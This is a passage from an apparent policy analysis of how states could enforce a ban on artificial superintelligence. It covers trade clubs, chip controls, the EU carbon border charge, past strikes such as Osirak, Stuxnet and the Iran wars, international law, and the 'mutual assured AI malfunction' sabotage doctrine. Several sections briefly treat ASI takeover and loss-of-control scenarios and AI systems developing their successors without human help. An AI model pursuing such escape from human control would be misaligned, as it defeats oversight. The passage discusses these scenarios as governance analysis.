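Nordhaus assumed that countries would first change trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg don't find this credible. Countries avoid taxing each other's goods largely because they expect retaliation, so an outsider that promised not to retaliate would have a strong incentive to break its promise.

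In the earlier example, retaliation raises the tipping point from two other members to seven. It also makes members less willing to keep up the penalty, because a member and an outsider each lose 1.5 in a trade war and would both gain by ending it. The threat would therefore fail Barrett's test, like most of the punishments in earlier sections.

In 2012, the EU began charging airlines for emissions on all flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress prepared a law that would let the government forbid American airlines to pay. In November, the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. The charge still applies to flights within Europe, which outside governments had less reason to object to.

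Results from laboratory experiments are mixed. Barrett and Dannenberg let groups vote on whether to link trade to contributions to a public good. In one version, a single vote could impose the link on everyone, while in the other, the link took effect only if enough players supported it to pass the tipping point. Groups tried linkage more often when one player could impose it, but they then failed more often to coordinate. They earned more overall when linkage needed broad support, especially when the gains from trade were small compared with those from the public good.

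*Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested harsher conditions. It had 315 students play 30 rounds in groups of three, each with a large, a medium and a small player. A player who joined the club promised to contribute if another did and to punish anyone who didn't. Each point spent on punishment took 8 points from the small player, 5 from the medium one or only 2 from the large one, and the target could strike back. Players cooperated more with the club than without it, but they did not earn more in total. A trade club would have the same imbalance, since its members could hurt Uruguay much more easily than the United States.

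### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU is now trying a milder version of a club. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from producing these goods. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A government whose country exports these goods to the EU can therefore keep that money by taxing the emissions itself, instead of letting the EU collect it.

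Several governments have moved in that direction. Brazil passed a law creating a national carbon market in December 2024. China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025, but it had planned this for years, so the EU's charge was only part of the reason. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 with provisions for emissions trading. These governments responded before anyone had paid the charge, because importers will not start buying certificates for their 2026 emissions until February 2027.

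Other countries have resisted the charge. India calls it protectionist, and Russia challenged it at the WTO in May 2025. That August, the EU promised the United States more flexibility in applying it as part of a wider trade deal, which shows that a large trading partner can bargain for exceptions. These responses fit Nordhaus's view that a charge on the carbon content of a few goods puts only modest pressure on other countries.

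### Market access as a reward for regulating AI

Robert Trager and colleagues applied the club idea to AI in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its inspectors would check whether a country's AI rules and enforcement met an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, which is a way to address second-order free-riding.

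The proposal draws on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks treat customers in those countries with more suspicion to protect themselves, so nobody has to order each bank to impose the penalty. Many governments have changed their laws to get off the list.

Certification would also face the problem that made part of Article 4 unworkable. A customs officer can recognise an AI chip, just as one can recognise a refrigerator, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI system to design a car. AI services sold directly to customers are easier to identify, so MIRI's proposed import ban is more practical than one covering everything made with AI.

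Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting them, mainly by controlling chips. Access to chips and AI would attract new members, as help with nuclear power attracted countries to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

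O'Keefe was writing about safe development, not a ban, and a ban on ASI would leave less to share. A coalition could still offer its members computing power and permitted AI systems, and withhold them from outsiders. But withholding them costs members money, because a company that can't sell chips to outsiders loses revenue, whereas a tariff raises revenue. Denying chips also works only if nearly every supplier takes part. The coalition could combine the two measures, using revenue from tariffs on outsiders' AI services to compensate its chipmakers.

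### An AI coalition with a fifth of the world economy

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population. The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have roughly 30% of world output but less than 10% of world population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to bring the agreement into force. That gives a few large developing countries strong bargaining power, which they could use to ask for a fund like the Montreal Protocol's.

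The drafters expect trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the coalition grows, until even a superpower would rather join. Nothing suggests that this tipping point lies at 20% of the world economy. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once it was ratified by countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. A country outside a coalition with a fifth of the world economy could still trade freely with the other four fifths. If the United States punished members, that country might lose more by joining than by staying out.

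American exports are worth about 11% of the country's economic output. If the coalition bought a quarter of them and then stopped, sales worth nearly 3% of output would be at risk, though American companies could find other buyers for some of those goods. The loss would be painful but bearable for the United States, which can also put pressure on members one at a time. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services, paid mainly by American companies, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

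The coalition could reduce this risk by adopting two thresholds. Once members account for 20% of world imports, they could start sharing evidence, restricting chip exports and drafting joint tariffs. The tariffs would take effect only at a higher share, perhaps half, when leaving would hurt a member more than American pressure could.

### A violator that can manage without its trading partners

Excluding a country from trade works best when it needs what the members sell. China is building its own chip industry to avoid depending on imports. MIRI thinks China's progress is slow because the hardware is so complex, and expects chips outside the coalition to wear out or become obsolete. That would shrink an outsider's stock of usable chips over several years, which is too slow to stop a project that is nearly finished.

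The United States already withholds its best chips from China for its own reasons, so a coalition can't threaten to cut China off from them. The coalition could offer to supply them under supervision if China joined. But in 2026 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying even the chips the United States allowed them to have, which suggests it would not give up much for better ones.

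Exclusion from trade in general would hurt more, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from ASI might accept the loss. If it lost $500 billion a year for three years and then had a 20% chance of success, the attempt would be worthwhile if it valued success at more than $7.5 trillion, only about a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. If it expected to need 20 years, with the same annual loss and odds, success would have to be worth more than $50 trillion. A trade club is therefore most likely to deter a superpower while ASI still looks distant, which is also when other governments have the least reason to form one.

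Tipping can also work in reverse. MIRI warns that if one state rushes to build ASI and others doubt they can stop it, those with enough hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race. In the example with retaliation, a club of ten remains stable if one or two members leave. If three leave, each of the remaining seven has only six partners and would gain 2.5 by leaving too.

The club looks more useful against countries that would help a violator than against the violator. A government that rents out data centres or resells chips wants to earn money, and cannot expect ASI to make up for the markets it would lose. Members would have good reason to close their markets to such a country, because its companies would otherwise undercut theirs. If enough of these countries joined, a superpower would have to build ASI with what it had at home, and its rivals would know much better where to look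 for the project.

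## Force and sabotage by a single state

A rival that knew where an ASI project was could try to destroy it without first forming a coalition, because attacks and sabotage are close to best-shot goods, where the outcome depends on the single strongest effort. But the attacking state faces the retaliation and the blame, while others share the benefit. When Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Germany took no part, but its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for all of us.

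Single states can also use force too often. A government deciding whether to attack counts its own losses but may ignore those of other countries. If several governments can each act alone, the one most convinced of the danger will act, even if it is wrong. Suppose five states watch a harmless data centre, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for an ASI project and attacking. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Having to persuade other governments first is slow, but it guards against such mistakes.

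### Osirak and Stuxnet

States have used or threatened force against other countries' weapons programmes several times, with very different results.

| Case | Who acted | Who else stood to gain | Who bore the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel | Iran and Iraq's other neighbours | Israel, lightly | Reactor destroyed, but a secret programme followed |
| Stuxnet, around 2010 | Probably the United States and Israel | States that feared an Iranian bomb | Possibly American banks and a Saudi oil company | A short delay |
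| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | The same states | Israel, and everyone who relied on inspections | Enrichment plants wrecked, but most of the critical uranium probably survived |
| Iran, 2026 | The United States and Israel | The same states, if it prevents a bomb | The attackers, the Gulf states, Lebanon and energy importers | Little known change in the nuclear programme |
| Syria, 2013 | The United States threatened to | Syrian civilians and neighbouring countries | Many countries, which shared the work of removal | Most of the chemical weapons removed |

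On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Iran, which was at war with Iraq, had bombed the site the previous September with little effect. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and held back deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel for about two months.

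The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Osirak reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret bomb programme. By 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might otherwise have had one when it invaded Kuwait. Either way, it took the Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end the programme, and many more countries paid for those.

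Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The malware disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at Iran's Natanz plant, and Iran soon replaced them. Hackers whom American officials linked to Iran later attacked American banks and wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Nobody has proved that this was revenge for Stuxnet, but if it was, Saudi Arabia was harmed in retaliation for an operation that others had carried out.

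### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA board's finding against it, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June (Infobae, *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas*, 2026). The attacks seem to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. But the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was intact, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan (Newsmax, *IAEA Report*, 2026). Iran had 440.9 kg of it before the attacks, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

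The attacks also deprived other governments of their best source of information. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily and had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By autumn 2026, Iran admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power plant, and the agency could not say where the uranium was.

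The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks, and says it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. Under an AI ban, a government could likewise refuse to show inspectors its data centres for fear of giving a rival a list of targets.

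On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and President Trump said the aim was to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the damaged sites since June 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not trying to rebuild its enrichment capability.

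This is good evidence that the 2025 attacks did lasting damage, and it weakens the case for the second war. But satellite images can't show what is inside tunnels, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant is. Shafaq News reported that the agency's overall assessment had barely changed after three months of fighting.

The second war has cost far more than the first. The US military had spent $48.3 billion by 13 November, not counting damage to its bases, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran war has cost US more than $48 billion, Pentagon official says*. Replacing munitions alone was estimated the previous month to cost more than $29 billion (Khaleej Times' *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026)). By mid-June, the war had killed 13 American service members, nearly 60 people in Israel, more than 3,300 in Iran and 3,826 in Lebanon,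 according to WKNO's *Here's how much the Iran war cost* (2026). The article also cites a Moody's Analytics estimate that the war had cost American consumers and taxpayers $132 billion.

The war also hurt countries that had no say in the decision to attack Iran. Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, and some countries in Asia and Africa had to ration fuel. A ceasefire ended the heaviest fighting in April, and a memorandum followed in June, but the United States later resumed its attacks. Bahrain was still intercepting Iranian missiles or drones in mid-November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

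An attack on an AI project could similarly fail to end it. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but a copy of a trained model fits on a few storage drives, which are much easier to hide than uranium. The researchers would still know how they had built the model.

### Syria's red line

In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The British government asked Parliament to support military action in principle, but on 29 August 2013 the House of Commons refused by 285 votes to 272. Many members remembered the false intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. Obama then asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. France was still willing to join an attack but did not want to act without the United States.

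Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons to avoid being bombed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. Several countries helped pay for the disarmament, including some that had been unwilling to bomb Syria. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals, Italy provided a port, and Russia and China helped escort the shipments. The United States neutralised the most dangerous chemicals aboard a converted cargo ship.

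The removal of Syria's chemical weapons was incomplete, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. Still, a threat from reluctant enforcers probably achieved more than a limited airstrike would have. President Bashar al-Assad could give up chemical weapons and stay in power. A government that thought its survival depended on ASI would find a similar demand much harder to accept.

### What international law allows

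The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional test comes from US secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

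An unfinished ASI project would not meet this test, because its owner might not intend to attack anyone, and the danger could be months away. Waiting until the danger was imminent might leave no time to stop it. Governments that invoke imminence in such cases have trouble explaining why the danger was imminent. In April 2026, Congressman Adam Smith pointed out that the Trump administration had called an Iranian bomb an "imminent threat" when it started the war, but now said it had already "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities (KIOS, *The Iran war now has a price tag ($25 billion)*, 2026).

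The MIRI draft treaty would have members agree in advance that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Their consent would make an attack on an illegal project in a member country easier to justify legally, though lawyers could dispute whether a treaty can override the UN Charter.

States can also respond to a violation with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as freezing another government's assets. Countermeasures may not involve force. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission left open whether states not injured by a violation may take them. Many governments have since acted as if uninjured states may, for example by freezing Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine.

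This uncertainty may matter less between members of an AI ban. Under the commission's rules, every party to a treaty counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, and disarmament treaties are the standard example. A member such as Portugal could take countermeasures against another member that was building ASI, even if Portugal was not the target. But a country that never joined would not have broken the treaty, so other governments would have to use measures that are legal anyway, such as most export controls.

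### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Not all proposals to attack AI projects depend on a treaty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) mentions a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted members of an international agreement to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to protect themselves by stopping a rival's project, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

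They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had ASI could overpower its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use ASI peacefully, and would also be in danger if it lost control.
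3. Advanced AI projects need large data centres and fragile supply chains, so rivals can find and disrupt them.
4. A state that expects this will avoid an open bid for dominance.

Rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and attack data centres physically only as a last resort.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival sabotage it. Iklé saw the same problem in answering a secret nuclear test merely by restoring the military balance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage is useful even if it fails to deter. It would slow the project and force the violator to spend money on protection, and a violator that carried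 on regardless would reveal its intentions. This reply is plausible, but it defends MAIM as a way to delay ASI that puts some burden on the enforcer, whereas the original hope was that the threat would usually be enough.

Another dispute concerns when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable but AI progress is gradual, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that a recursion could produce ASI within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they had better verification.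 A treaty limit on computing power would help, because computing power is easier to measure than the share of research that humans still do.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could reliably identify an attacker and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja think this doesn't matter, because MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds, whether or not the victim knows who did it. Sabotage can work anonymously, but a victim that doesn't know who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

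MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that stability would require each side to know enough about the other's projects and be sufficiently able to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learned to prevent covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

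Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, prefer to make countries less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends mutual restraint. Resilience could make governments less afraid of a rival's first move, and so less likely to start a war by mistake. But if it protected data centres from attack, a state would find it harder to enforce a ban by striking those of a violator.

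In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later, that effort led to a second, much larger war. Iran was also an easier target than an AI superpower would be, since it had no nuclear weapons and could not stop American bombers from reaching its main sites.

### Whether rivalry removes free-riding

Rivalry makes enforcement much more likely when the violator is a superpower. If China were about to build ASI, the United States would have an extra reason to act, because it would fear Chinese dominance as well as a global disaster. It also could not expect anyone else to act.

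Even so, states do not always attack a rival's programme when they can. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States once considered crippling China's nuclear programme. American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action in 1963, but Moscow was not interested. The United States had the means to attack before China had a bomb, but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

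A rival's aims also differ from a ban's. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's AI model could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might restore the balance of power, but it would give a second government a system that the ban was meant to prevent. Concern for the balance of power might also lead the United States to sabotage a Chinese project while continuing its own.

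The threat of sabotage could still support a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would give rivals a reason to accept inspections, since neither would want the other to have to guess what was happening in its data centres. Under a treaty, sabotage would be a response to a breach of agreed limits. Other members would still free-ride on the two superpowers, but they could reduce the superpowers' burden by sharing intelligence and replacing any trade that a target cut off in retaliation.

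### When the violator has nuclear weapons

A nuclear arsenal does not deter every attack. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia responded with conventional strikes. But the two countries were already at war. A peacetime Chinese attack on an American data centre would be riskier because it would start a conflict between nuclear powers.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, since the US suggested in its 2018 nuclear strategy that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. They think Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

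Suppose the Chinese government sees a 30% chance that an American project will lead to domination, and believes an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this. The attack would reduce the risk of domination by 15 percentage points. If the government considers nuclear war twice as bad as domination, it should attack only if the attack raises the risk of nuclear war by less than 7.5 percentage points. A government that expected ASI to kill everyone would consider that outcome at least as bad as nuclear war, and could accept an increase of 15 points or more.

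Waiting for better evidence might not make it easier to decide whether to attack. If the Chinese government became 80% sure that the project would lead to domination, it could accept a 20-percentage-point increase in the risk of nuclear war. But if the Americans had meanwhile protected the project enough to cut an attack's chance of success to 10%, the acceptable increase would fall to 4 points. The best time to attack may therefore be early, when the evidence is weakest and other governments are least likely to approve.

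### Why smaller states may acquiesce

Most governments could not carry out such an attack, and their opposition would not necessarily stop one. Israeli aircraft crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace without permission on their way to Osirak. A small country that feared ASI might welcome an attack on a violator but say nothing in public, to avoid retaliation. It might also have to accept a violation by an ally that protects it, because it could not stop the project or easily replace the ally.

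Small states matter more if they host bases or are within range of the target's weapons. In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon. South Korea's president opposed the idea because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response. The United States also had to consider its own troops, and it negotiated a deal that October. Similarly, Japan might support sabotage of a Chinese ASI project if it had a firm promise of protection, but oppose a missile strike launched from American bases in Japan.
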